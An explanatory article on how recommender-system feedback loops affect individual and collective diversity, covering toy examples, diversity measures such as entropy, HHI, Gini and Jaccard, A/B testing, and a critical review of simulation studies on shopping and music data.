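# Feedback loops in recommender systems and how online experiments measure their effect on diversity

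## How a recommender learns from its own choices, and how diversity is counted

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the items, such as videos, products, songs or news stories, that each user of an online service sees. Online shops, streaming services and social networks use recommender systems. Recommended content makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on modern platforms, according to De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026).

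A recommender learns what to recommend from records of what people clicked, played or bought. But people can only click on what they see, and the recommender selects most of that, so its past choices shape the data it learns from next. Researchers call this a feedback loop. Many suspect that it narrows what people see, either by giving each person more and more of the same or by steering everybody towards the same few hits.

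Researchers study the feedback loop's effect on diversity through simulations and randomised tests. Simulations model the loop, often over years of simulated time, while randomised tests compare real users who received different recommendations. Both methods need a numerical measure of diversity. Several are in common use, and on the same data one can rise while another falls.

### Once round the loop

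*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the feedback loop into three stages: users produce data, the data train a model, and the model serves recommendations back to users.

Suppose a video app has six series, on baking, chess, football, guitar, history and sailing. Each releases a new episode every day, and the app has room to show the user two episodes. She likes all six series equally and has a 50% chance of clicking on any episode she is shown. The app has no record of these preferences. It only counts how many times it has shown her each series and how many times she has clicked, and scores each series as (clicks + 1) / (showings + 5). A series with no history starts at 1/5, or 0.20.

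On the first day all six series tie, so the app picks two at random, baking and chess. She clicks on baking and skips chess. Overnight the app retrains, which here means recalculating the scores. Baking rises to 2/6, or 0.33, chess falls to 1/6, or 0.17, and the four series she has not seen stay at 0.20. On the second day the app shows baking and one of those four, football, and she clicks on both. Baking rises to 0.43 and football to 0.33.

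From the third day on, baking and football have the highest scores. Football would drop back below 0.20 straight away only if she skipped its next five episodes, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Far more often, both scores climb towards the true figure of 0.50, while guitar, history and sailing stay at 0.20 indefinitely and chess stays at 0.17 because she skipped one episode. After a month, she looks from the log like someone who watches baking and football. Her taste has not changed, and the app's predictions for everything it shows her are about right.

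Real systems follow the same steps for millions of users. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) describe these steps in general form in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. A scoring function R(u, i, t) estimates the relevance of item i to user u at time t. The recommender shows the k items with the highest scores (20 in their simulations), and users choose. At the end of each period, which they set at one month, the model retrains on the accumulated choices.

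One classic scoring method, matrix factorisation, is more refined than a ratio of counts. It represents every user and every item as a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. With only two numbers, one for comedy and one for horror, a film at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for a user at (0.9, 0.1). A horror film at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18 for the same user. Training finds the values that best reproduce past behaviour. Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering, which recommends items that similar users chose or that people often choose together.

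Larger platforms now use neural networks, but they still rank items by predicted response. According to PPC Land's trade-press report *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code that the social network X published in January 2026 ranks posts by the estimated probability that a user will engage with them.

### What the log leaves out

The guitar series has no clicks because the app never showed it, but it looks the same in the log as a series the user saw and ignored. Chen and colleagues use the term exposure bias for this problem, in which a missing click can mean that the user disliked an item or never had the chance to see it. A model that treats every missing click as dislike will give lower scores to whatever the previous model left out.

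People also click more on items near the top of a list whether or not those items suit them, so highly ranked items look more appealing than they are. Star ratings are skewed too, because users choose what to rate. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier survey that, for comparison, asked people to rate randomly chosen items. When people chose for themselves, they mostly rated items they liked or found especially good or especially bad.

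A standard correction for data of this kind is to weight each observation by one over its probability of entering the log, so a click on something the app shows one time in ten counts ten times. This works only if the probability is above zero. In the toy app, the chance of showing guitar falls to zero after the second day, so from then on there are no guitar clicks to weight.

The direct remedy is to show some items at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users, did this for about two weeks in April and May 2022. Each time the recommender drew up a list for a selected user, the app had a fixed probability of replacing one video on it with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The published data contain 1.19 million of these random showings to 27,285 users. Over one month, the same users received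 322 million ordinary recommendations, about 270 for each random showing, spread over 32 million videos. Random showings annoy users and cost money, as Chen and colleagues point out, so platforms limit them. The broader practice of showing items of uncertain appeal to learn whether users like them is called exploration.

### How a small lead grows

Ranking can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into a large difference in exposure. If a model gives one song a 31 per cent chance of a click and another 30 per cent, and the screen has one slot, the first song gets it every time. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfectly accurate predictions, because the ranking itself creates the inequality. Once the first song collects all the new clicks, retraining can widen the one-point gap, which may have been due to chance.

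The best controlled demonstration that early luck can last comes from outside recommender research. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They randomly assigned visitors to one of two conditions. In one, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other, they also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. This let the researchers run the same market eight times.

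In all eight worlds downloads were more unequal than among people who chose without seeing the counts. The same song also fared differently from world to world, although the listeners were interchangeable. Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Inequality was greater in the second experiment, which listed the songs in one column with the most downloaded at the top, than in the first, which showed them in a random order for each visitor. That column amounts to a very simple recommender that ranks by popularity and updates after every download. However, it gave everybody in a world the same list, and visitors could see the counts, so the experiment did not test personal recommendations. *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity figures,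 and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

Unequal popularity does not prove that a recommender is at fault, because some items appeal to more people than others. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) separates this natural skew from the extra skew added by data collection, the model and the feedback loop. Popularity bias is the extra part, a tendency to favour popular items more than their popularity justifies. For example, if a video with 10 per cent of past plays gets 25 per cent of the recommendation slots, the extra 15 percentage points are popularity bias.

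A recommender can learn to over-recommend common items without being programmed to. *LLM Biases* (2026), a mathematical analysis of recommenders built on transformers (the type of neural network behind chatbots), derives conditions under which items that are frequent in the training data get stronger reinforcement early in training. If later training does not fully undo this effect, those items get more exposure than their frequency alone would give them, and they then make up even more of the next round's data. The same math applies within one person's history, where topics that dominate past viewing get disproportionate weight in later recommendations.

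A user's taste can move as well. De Pasquale and colleagues give a stylised model in which x, a number from 0 to 1, stands for a user's interest in a topic, and each recommendation r pulls it a little way:

x(next) = (1 − α) · x + α · r

The platform shows r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α at 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten rounds. This result follows directly from the assumptions that people drift towards whatever they see and that the platform always serves the nearer extreme. But according to the same tutorial, people also engage with things that enrage them, and the real value of α would have to be measured.

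### Two kinds of narrowing

The user of the toy app ended up with two of the six series, so her individual diversity, the variety within one person's consumption, fell. If the app had served a thousand users separately, chance would have given different people different pairs, and all six series would have kept an audience.

In the download experiment, downloads became more concentrated on the most popular songs. This is a fall in collective diversity, which is how evenly all users' combined consumption is spread over the catalogue. Collaborative filtering can have the same effect because it pools data, so one person's click on a hit also raises the hit's score for similar people. An individual's variety can rise at the same time. A listener who used to play one obscure band and now plays that band and two chart hits has more variety than before, even if millions of others have added the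 same two hits.

### Comparing two versions by chance

A service can use an A/B test to find out whether a recommender causes either kind of narrowing. It assigns each user at random to one of two or more groups, called arms. The treatment arm gets the change and the control arm does not. Because assignment is random, the arms are similar on average in both measured and unmeasured traits, so any later difference between them comes from either the change or chance. Comparing people who follow recommendations with people who search for themselves would not show whether the recommender is the cause, because the two groups may differ in age, spare time or curiosity, and any of these could explain why one group listens more widely.

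The estimate is then a subtraction: the average outcome in the treatment arm minus the average in the control arm. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, a study of podcast recommendations at Spotify, write it as an equation:

yᵢ = α + β·Tᵢ + δ·Xᵢ + εᵢ

Here y is the outcome for user i, and T is 1 in the treatment arm and 0 in control. X contains background facts such as age and gender, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Without X, α is the control average and β is the difference between the two arms' averages. Adding X mainly makes the estimate of β less noisy.

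The smaller the arms of an experiment, the larger the difference chance can produce between them. Suppose a diversity score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across users. With 1,000 users in each arm, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 0.02 between the averages, so a true effect of 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 users in each arm, the typical chance gap is about 0.002, and the same effect is easy to detect. This is why nearly all the informative tests come from large platforms.

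Margins of error are harder to calculate for collective measures, because each describes an arm's whole market, so even an arm of 100,000 users yields only one number. Researchers estimate the margin by bootstrapping, which means resampling the arm's users with replacement many times and recomputing the measure each time.

An A/B test also measures only what happens while it runs. If the model does not retrain on its users' behavior during the test, the difference between the arms is a static effect. This is the change in diversity from switching to a recommender before it has learned from its own output. The loop effect is the further change that comes from training on data the recommender has shaped. Comparing the arms is valid only if neither arm affects the other, an assumption that shared training data can break.

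### The measures

Most diversity measures start from shares. Let sᵢ be the fraction of a user's plays that go to category i or, for a whole market, the fraction of all plays that go to item i.

Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

Shannon entropy is 0 when all consumption falls into one category, and it rises as consumption spreads over more categories and more evenly. A listener who divides her time equally between two categories scores ln 2, or 0.69. Four equal categories give 1.39, and a 90–10 split between two categories gives 0.33.

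Entropy can mislead because it depends on how podcasts are labeled. Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among a podcast's category tags, so one episode of a show with four tags yields an entropy of 1.39, while one episode of a show with a single tag yields 0.

Entropy is also 0 for someone who listened to nothing. Suppose each arm has ten people. In control, two of them listen, each with an entropy of 0.69, so the average over all ten is 0.14. In treatment, five listen, each with an entropy of 0.50, so the average is 0.25. Average entropy is higher in treatment, even though the typical listener there has less varied listening. Leaving out the non-listeners does not solve the problem, because the treatment changed who listens, so the two groups of listeners are no longer a random split.

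The number of distinct items is the simplest measure of breadth, but it grows with volume. Someone who plays 200 songs a week will almost always play more distinct songs than someone who plays ten, and a larger experiment arm will cover more of the catalogue than a smaller one.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, HHI for short, is the sum of squared shares:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

The Herfindahl index, the sum of the items' squared shares, is 1 when one item accounts for everything and 1/N when N items have equal shares. Squaring the shares gives the largest items disproportionate weight in the total.

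The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income, averages the gaps between all pairs of items. For a market of N items it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / 2N

It runs from 0, where every item has the same share, towards 1, where one item has everything.

HHI and Gini often move together, but two markets can have the same Gini and different HHIs. For example, if five of ten films split all the viewing equally and the other five get none, the Gini is 0.5 and the HHI is 0.20. If instead one film takes 60 per cent and the other nine split the rest equally, the Gini is still 0.5 but the HHI is 0.38.

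*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. It uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate what would happen if every user got the same list of popular titles. The estimated HHI rose by 42.5 per cent, while the Gini fell by 0.1 per cent. The same estimate could therefore be described as a sharp rise in concentration or as no change, depending on the measure.

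Jaccard overlap compares two users directly. Divide the number of items both consumed by the number that at least one of them consumed:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index divides the number of videos two people both watched by the number that at least one of them watched. If each person watched ten videos and five were the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The average over all pairs of users measures how similar their viewing is, but it ignores how often they played each video.

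Intragroup diversity also concerns the differences between people, but it works with category shares:

ID = (1/n) Σᵤ [1 − cos(Γᵤ, Γ̄)]²

Γᵤ is the list of user u's category shares, and Γ̄ is the average of those lists over all n users. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have no category in common. The score is 0 if all users have the same mix and rises as their mixes move away from the average. It does not measure how varied any single user's mix is.

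### Two worked examples

Holtz and colleagues use a platform with four users and four items, A to D, to show how diversity measures can move in different directions. At first, each user consumes one item that no one else does. Then a recommender moves all four users to an equal mix of A and B. In a second, opposite example, four users each start by dividing their time equally among A to D, and then each moves to a single category that no one else consumes.

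| Measure | Level | One item each → all on A and B | Even spread → one category each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | Individual | 0 → 0.69 | 1.39 → 0 |
| Distinct items per user | Individual | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 |
| Mean Jaccard overlap | Between users | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Intragroup diversity | Between users | 0.25 → 0 | 0 → 0.25 |
| HHI of all consumption | Collective | 0.25 → 0.5 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
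| Gini of all consumption | Collective | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 |

For the intragroup score, a user with everything in one category has shares of (1, 0, 0, 0), and the average user has (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The cosine between the two is ½, so the score is (1 − ½)² = 0.25. After the move to A and B, the shares are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Eight of the ordered pairs differ by ½, for a total of 4. Dividing by 2N = 8 gives a Gini of 0.5.

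When all four users converge on A and B, each of them consumes a more varied mix than before, so a study that reported only entropy would show a gain, even though the market has lost half its items. When each user narrows to a different category, every individual loses three quarters of their range, but the collective figures stay the same because the four changes cancel out.

A claim that diversity fell is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure and the level. Results at different levels can differ in real data too. *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026) found that diversity scores computed for each participant correlated only weakly with the aggregate Shannon index (0.15 or less, not statistically significant).

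### A Gini that rewards playing one song forever

Even when a study states the level at which it measures diversity, its formula may not measure what the label suggests. Barlacchi and colleagues measure individual diversity with a Gini coefficient over the items a user has consumed, and treat a lower coefficient as more diversity. The calculation leaves out items the user never consumed.

A listener who plays a single song 100 times has a Gini coefficient of 0, the score for perfect equality, because there is no other song to compare it with. A second listener who plays the same song 97 times and three other songs once each scores 0.72, and so counts as much less diverse despite hearing more songs. If the second listener stopped playing the three other songs, their score would drop to 0, which would count as a large gain in diversity.

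Counting the whole catalogue reverses the order. If the catalogue held only those four songs, the single-song listener would score 0.75 and the other still 0.72. Barlacchi and colleagues count every item in their collective Gini, so this problem affects only their individual measure, which tracks how unevenly people divide their plays among the items they consume. That measure cannot show whether people consume more items or fewer, but reporting the number of distinct items alongside it would.

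### Shown and consumed

Each of these formulas can be applied to what users saw or to what they then chose. Exposure diversity is the variety in what the system shows, and consumption diversity is the variety in what people watch, play or buy. An app that adds documentaries nobody opens can raise exposure diversity but not consumption diversity. Consumption can also include items that users found without the recommender. Zielnicki and colleagues count all viewing on Netflix, including titles that users found by searching, so their figures reflect both the recommender's influence and what users looked for themselves.

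Exposure is closer to what the algorithm controls, and *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) measures diversity in the list that each user receives in each cycle. The paper combines the entropy of each user's list, the overlap between users, the Gini coefficient of all exposure, and coverage, which is how much of the catalogue the system shows to anybody. Coverage alone can make a system look more diverse than it is, since a recommender can show nearly every item once and still give most of its slots to a few items.

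The mix of items on a list can differ from the mix people see, so De Pasquale and colleagues weight each slot by the chance that a user looks at it. Suppose a list of ten has five cooking videos at the top and five history videos below. Without weights, the split is even and the entropy is 0.69. If the chance of looking at a slot is proportional to one over its rank, cooking gets 78 per cent of the visible exposure and the entropy is 0.53. A platform could therefore change its exposure diversity by reordering the list, without adding or removing videos.

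### Filter bubble, echo chamber, feedback loop

Public debate mostly uses other terms for these effects. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser popularised "filter bubble" in 2011. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, classified 144 articles and distinguished the two terms by level. A filter bubble affects one person, who gets items that conform to their existing preferences or beliefs. An echo chamber is an environment that reinforces the opinions or choices shared by a group. The toy app's user, with her baking and football, is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber, because the example involves no one else.

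Few other authors keep to these definitions. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collects a sample of the alternatives. For Pariser, a filter bubble is "a unique universe of information for each of us". Another author uses the term for groups who choose to talk among themselves, which needs no algorithm. Others use it for a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. Studies that measure filter bubbles have counted visits to news sites of the opposite political slant, or averaged the slant of videos that YouTube suggests. A person could be in a bubble by one of these tests but not by another, so the findings cannot simply be combined.

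Stray and colleagues prefer to study the feedback loop because researchers can test its parts one at a time. Their model has three variables: what people engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think. Engagement affects what the system shows, which affects what people think, which in turn affects what they engage with next. The recommender's design controls only the first of these causal links, while psychology and the rest of society govern the other two. The model also allows for limits, since people have finite time and other sources of information, and the loop may settle down after a few turns. In 2023 they judged that each link probably exists in some form, with effects that were often small or dependent on context, and that no study had yet measured all three consistently enough to connect them.

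They also hold that the loop matters only if it changes what people think. The toy app suggests otherwise, because its user lost four series she would have enjoyed even though her opinions and tastes never changed. Barlacchi and colleagues define the loop by behaviour alone, as choices that become training data and recommendations that influence later choices. A platform's A/B test can study the loop only in this narrower sense, because the logs record what people played, not what they believe.

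## Simulated feedback loops in shopping and music

A simulation can show how a feedback loop changes people's choices by running the same simulated people through several years twice, once with a recommender that learns from them and once without, which is impossible with real people. The researcher writes a rule for how people choose, has an algorithm recommend items to the simulated people, and retrains the algorithm on what they pick. The results apply to real people only to the extent that the rule matches how they choose.

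### Recommending whatever leads

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) first models a market with two products, white and black. Without a recommendation, customers buy white with probability p. Before each purchase, the recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the suggestion with probability r. White therefore sells with probability p(1 − r) + r while it leads and p(1 − r) while it trails.

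When p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, white's market share settles at 0.70 without a recommender. With one, it settles at 0.85 if white takes an early lead and at 0.35 if black does. White ends up leading in 73 per cent of markets, so in the other 27 per cent the product that most people prefer ends up with the smaller share. On average, white's share ends 0.30 away from an even split, compared with 0.20 without recommendations.

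In the same paper, Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 shoppers and 50 products on a two-dimensional map. Shoppers prefer nearby products but know only some of them. A recommendation makes the shopper permanently aware of a product and more likely to choose it for that one purchase. Each run had 200 periods of purchases without recommendations and 200 with them, and the results were averaged over 1,000 runs for each of two collaborative filters. One recommended the product that similar shoppers had bought most. The other divided similar shoppers' purchases of each product by its total sales, to give popular products less weight.

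| | Collective Gini | Distinct items bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Plain collaborative filter | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Filter that discounts hits | 0.74 | 1.83 |

The result in the bottom row gave rise to what researchers now call the diversity paradox, in which each person buys a wider range of products while the market as a whole becomes more concentrated. Shoppers discovered products that were new to them but that other people were already buying.

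A filter's effect on concentration also depends on what the shop used before. A list of the five best sellers produced a Gini of 0.85, higher than either filter did. Replacing that list with a collaborative filter would lower concentration, while adding the same filter to a shop that had no suggestions would raise it.

### Retraining, and tastes that move

Fleder and Hosanagar's filters updated with every sale, so their simulations do not isolate the effect of updating on concentration. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that retrained at every step. In each simulated community, 100 users each consumed one item per step, without repeats. Each user had a fixed true benefit from every item, which was hidden from these recommenders.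 For comparison, the researchers also simulated an ideal recommender that ranked items by true benefit.

They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap between their histories with the Jaccard index. After a single training, overlap rose slightly above the level under ideal recommendations and then returned to it. With repeated training, overlap kept growing for every algorithm except random recommendation, without a matching gain in benefit. The users who lost the most benefit tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like that of the user they were paired with.

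Of the early simulations, this one comes closest to isolating a loop effect, though the comparison is not clean. The recommenders that trained once had 50 steps of start-up data and ran for 50 steps. Those that retrained had ten steps of start-up data and ran for 90, so they also had longer to influence users. The experiment shows users becoming more alike, but it could not show any user consuming fewer distinct items, because each user consumed one new item per step.

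Tastes never change in either of these models. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked what happens when they do. Let μ(t) be a user's interest in one item after it has appeared t times, on a scale with no upper or lower limit. A high value means an almost certain click and a low one almost none. Each showing changes the interest by an amount that depends on its current level and on chance:

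μ(t+1) = μ(t) + f(μ(t), ξ(t))

Here the ξ(t) are independent random draws. Write F(μ, x) for the probability that the change is x or less when interest stands at μ. Jiang and colleagues prove two results for an item that the system keeps showing indefinitely:

- **Weak degeneracy.** Suppose F is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, and there is a level μ° such that F(μ, 0) < 1 for every μ at or above μ° and F(μ, 0) > 0 for every μ at or below it. In words, interest above that level always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling. Then, with probability one, the size of μ(t) eventually exceeds any bound, though it may come back.
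- **Strong degeneracy.** Suppose also that no single change is larger than some constant, and that for some ε > 0 the average change is above ε when interest is high enough and below −ε when it is low enough. Then μ(t) goes to plus or minus infinity and stays away.

The conditions for weak degeneracy are so mild that a user whose interest rises or falls by one unit on a coin toss meets them, even though nothing reinforces that interest. Strong degeneracy does require a feedback effect, in which strong interest tends to grow and strong dislike tends to deepen. When Jiang and colleagues tested their models on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, whether users showed this effect depended on the proxy used for interest.

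If people do behave like that, the recommender mainly controls how fast their interests become extreme. In a simulation with 100 items, five shown at a time, a system that knew each user's interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than two standard learning algorithms that had to explore, and random recommendation was slowest. Adding some random noise to the perfectly informed system sped up the process, because it helped the system find the items whose appeal grew fastest, but noise beyond a certain level slowed it down. Steadily adding new items helped most, since the system then didn't need to keep showing the same ones. Random recommendation stopped driving interests to extremes once the pool grew with the square root of time, while one of the two learning algorithms needed it to grow in proportion to time.

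Users can also respond to poor recommendations by leaving. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model a majority group and a niche group who visit more often when the recommender serves them correctly and less often when it does not. The recommender keeps adjusting to the users who visit. If the two groups are hard enough for the model to tell apart, and the majority's share of users is above a threshold, the system tends towards a state with no niche users. The harder the groups are to tell apart, the lower the threshold. The proof assumes two kinds of user and item, user features that follow bell curves, and a recommender that learns much faster than people change their habits. A test that measures diversity only among the remaining users could miss this effect.

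### Two years of simulated months

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi and colleagues simulate feedback loops starting from real shopping and music records. The shopping data are Amazon purchase histories that 5,027 people in the United States volunteered to researchers. The music data are listening histories from 992 users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people play. After dropping people with gaps in their activity, the team kept 1,021 shoppers with 1,448 items and 366 listeners with 9,254 artists.

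The 1,448 Amazon "items" appear to be product categories rather than products. The raw data hold 939,082 products in 1,871 categories, and the paper's examples are labelled "coffee" and "electrical outlet". Buying a second brand of coffee would then count as a repeat purchase.

The simulation uses six months of real data to train and tune each recommender, then runs for 24 simulated months, retraining the recommender after each month. Each simulated person picks as many items each day as the real person did on that date. The researchers tested eight recommenders. Six, including ItemKNN and SpectralCF, use only past behaviour. ItemKNN suggests items that often occur together in people's histories, and SpectralCF looks for patterns in the whole network of users and items. The other two, DeepFM and DCN-V2, also use facts about users and items. Every combination ran five times.

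For each pick, the simulated user follows the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate, and draws at random from its list of 20 items, favoring those with higher scores. Otherwise the user chooses without it. Barlacchi and colleagues tried η at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

A user who chooses alone draws from a private shortlist. Globally popular items make up 40 per cent of it, items the user has consumed most often another 40 per cent, and random items new to the user the remaining 20 per cent. The chance of picking item i from the shortlist is

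P(i) = exp(Vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/τ)

where

Vᵢ = c + G · log(1 + sᵢ) + λ / (1 + sᵢ) + noise

In this formula, sᵢ is the item's popularity among all users and G is the user's own Gini coefficient, so people with more uneven habits lean more towards popular items. The λ term gives rare items a small boost. The number τ controls how random choices are and is estimated from how quickly each real person took up new items. The term c, the user's average number of interactions, is the same for every item, so it cancels out.

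V does not represent a user's liking for particular items. Personal taste enters only through the past favourites in the user's shortlist.

### Comparing adoption rates, and following one rate over time

Barlacchi and colleagues analyze their results in two ways, one of which compares the final month across adoption rates. On Last.fm, the average individual Gini fell sharply as adoption rose for all eight recommenders, so people who relied on recommendations spread their plays more evenly over the artists they played. The change was mild on Amazon, where the Gini fell steadily for some recommenders and, for others, rose slightly at moderate adoption before falling again at high adoption.

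On Amazon, collective Gini generally rose with adoption. With SpectralCF, it rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. The average overlap between two shoppers more than doubled for SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR (a form of matrix factorisation). On Last.fm, collective Gini changed little, and overlap rose by 15 per cent at most.

The Amazon figures look like the diversity paradox again. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) had already reported this paradox in a larger sample of 2,191 shoppers from the same data, in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They concluded that the feedback loop broadens individual purchases while it concentrates demand, and that medium and heavy buyers account for most of the broadening.

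Four months later, in the 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues called the individual gain "illusory", based on the month-to-month results at each adoption rate. At every rate and on both datasets, the average individual Gini rose throughout the 24 months. With heavier reliance on recommendations, it started lower but rose similarly. They conclude that the loop erodes individual diversity whatever the adoption rate, and that the paradox largely comes from comparing end points.

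### The drift at adoption zero

The simulated users' individual Gini also rises when the adoption rate η is 0, meaning they never pick anything from the recommender's list. Retraining the recommender cannot affect them, so something else must cause the rise.

The choice rule is a likely cause, because it gives the simulated users a feedback loop of their own. Four fifths of each shortlist consists of hits or the user's own past favourites, and the simulation refreshes the shortlist every month. Whatever someone buys often one month is therefore more likely to be on their shortlist the next. Users whose habits become more uneven also lean more towards hits, because the formula multiplies popularity by G.

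The recommender can account only for the difference between the drift at a given adoption rate and the drift at zero adoption. That difference seems small for individual Gini, which Barlacchi and colleagues describe as rising similarly at every rate. The evidence of an effect is stronger for collective Gini on Amazon, where higher adoption made concentration rise faster in the early months before the rise slowed.

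Comparing adoption rates at the end of the run resembles an A/B test, because the same simulated people start from the same histories, go through 24 rounds of retraining and differ only in how much they use the recommender. Following one rate over time resembles a before-and-after study with no control group, so the end-of-run comparison is at least as strong a method. The gain in evenness at high adoption was still there after two simulated years of the loop, so calling it illusory goes too far.

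The end-point comparison still mixes the static effect with the loop effect, and the static effect may account for much of the most dramatic result. In the accuracy test before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations covered 1.7 per cent of the Amazon catalogue, or about 25 of the 1,448 items. DCN-V2 covered 4.1 per cent and BPR 7.5 per cent, while the other five recommenders covered at least 39 per cent. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR were also the three that concentrated demand most. If everyone bought evenly from only 25 items, the collective Gini would be 0.98 without any retraining. Separating the two effects would require another condition in which users follow a recommender that never retrains, as in Chaney and colleagues' single-training runs.

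### More uneven is not the same as narrower

Barlacchi and colleagues write that the loop "progressively narrows individuals' consumption set". Their individual Gini cannot measure this narrowing, as the example of the one-song listener showed. It also tends to rise as a person's history gets longer, even if their habits never change.

Barlacchi and colleagues calculate the Gini coefficient from a user's consumption history, which grows through the simulation, and some of the rise in the coefficient may come from that growth alone. Suppose a listener plays her favourite artist five times every month, and also plays five artists she has never heard before, once each. After one month her Gini is 0.33. After a year she has played the favourite 60 times and 60 other artists once each, and her Gini is 0.48, even though her habits are the same and she has now heard 61 artists instead of six. This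 effect would appear at every adoption rate, including zero.

Individual Gini has the same weakness when it falls. On Last.fm with SpectralCF, nearly every artist ended with about the same number of distinct listeners as at the start. Barlacchi and colleagues accept that individual Gini fell here because people divided their plays differently among artists they already knew, not because they explored. An appendix chart tracks individual item coverage, which is closer to what "narrowing" means, but the paper bases its argument on the Gini.

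The simulation supports a narrower claim than the paper's abstract makes. On Amazon, some recommenders concentrate demand and make shoppers more alike, and these effects grow as people rely on them more. The simulation does not show that recommenders reduce the number of different things a person consumes.

### What the choice rule decides

The samples are small, with 1,021 shoppers and 366 listeners, and unusual, because everyone in them was a volunteer or a member of a music-logging service and was active enough to pass the filter. Averaging five runs reduces the randomness in the simulated choices but does not make the users more representative. The simulation also fixes how much each person consumes, so nobody can buy more because the suggestions are good or leave because they are bad.

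A larger sample would not fix a wrong choice rule. Fleder and Hosanagar tested a different rule in their own model by adding a preference for variety, which made shoppers less likely to repeat recent purchases. When that preference was strong enough, the filter that discounts hits lowered the collective Gini by 0.03 or more, whereas it had raised the Gini by 0.02 under the original rule. The plain filter still raised concentration in every version they tried.

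*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* replaces the formula with a language model. Each simulated shopper has a profile based on a real Amazon history and a memory of recent purchases, which the language model uses to pick one item from the recommended list. The study simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys, over 15 rounds with retraining after each.

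The simulation compared two conventional recommenders with two generative ones, which represent each item as a short sequence of codes and recommend items by generating these sequences. The generative recommenders generally kept each shopper's list broader and made shoppers' lists converge more slowly. But the range of codes they produced could still shrink as the rounds went on. The range stayed broader in larger models, and it narrowed more when the codes were based on data on who bought what than when they were based on the meaning of the items.

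This choice rule is richer than a formula, but a language model may not tire of repetition as a person would. Every shopper also had to choose from the list in every round, which amounts to an adoption rate of 1. The study can therefore rank recommenders, but it has no counterpart to the run at adoption zero, so it cannot show how much narrowing would have happened without recommendations.

### Whether corrections last

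If the loop concentrates attention, a platform could adjust its recommendations to compensate. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a one-time correction may fail, because the mechanism behind the imbalance keeps running and can bring it back.

In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach tested two corrections over 50 rounds of recommendation and retraining. Both reorder the list that an ordinary recommender produces. xQuAD moves up items outside the small group of hits that accounts for 80 per cent of all interactions. Calibration makes the mix of popular and obscure items on a user's list resemble the mix in that user's history. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each correction acts.

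In every round, each simulated user picked one item uniformly at random from a list of 30. The recommendations of almost all of the eight algorithms still became more concentrated over time, and the average popularity of the recommended items grew faster than it would have with random recommendations. Because users did not prefer popular items within the list, the bias towards those items came from the algorithms and the data they started with.

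On MovieLens-1M, a dense dataset with 5,949 users and 2,810 films, both corrections kept popularity bias down for all 50 rounds but needed weights of 0.6 or 0.8 to make a notable difference. On Epinions, a much sparser set of product ratings, they sometimes had little effect. Recommendations from BPR, the algorithm that favoured popular items most on that dataset, could become less fair to unpopular items over time even with a strong correction.

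These results are compatible with the warning from De Pasquale and colleagues, because the simulated platform reapplied the corrections in every round. The feedback loop could also weaken calibration, which takes the user's history as its target, because the simulation adds every new pick to that history. If the recommender has already steered someone towards hits, a list that matches their history will continue to include them.

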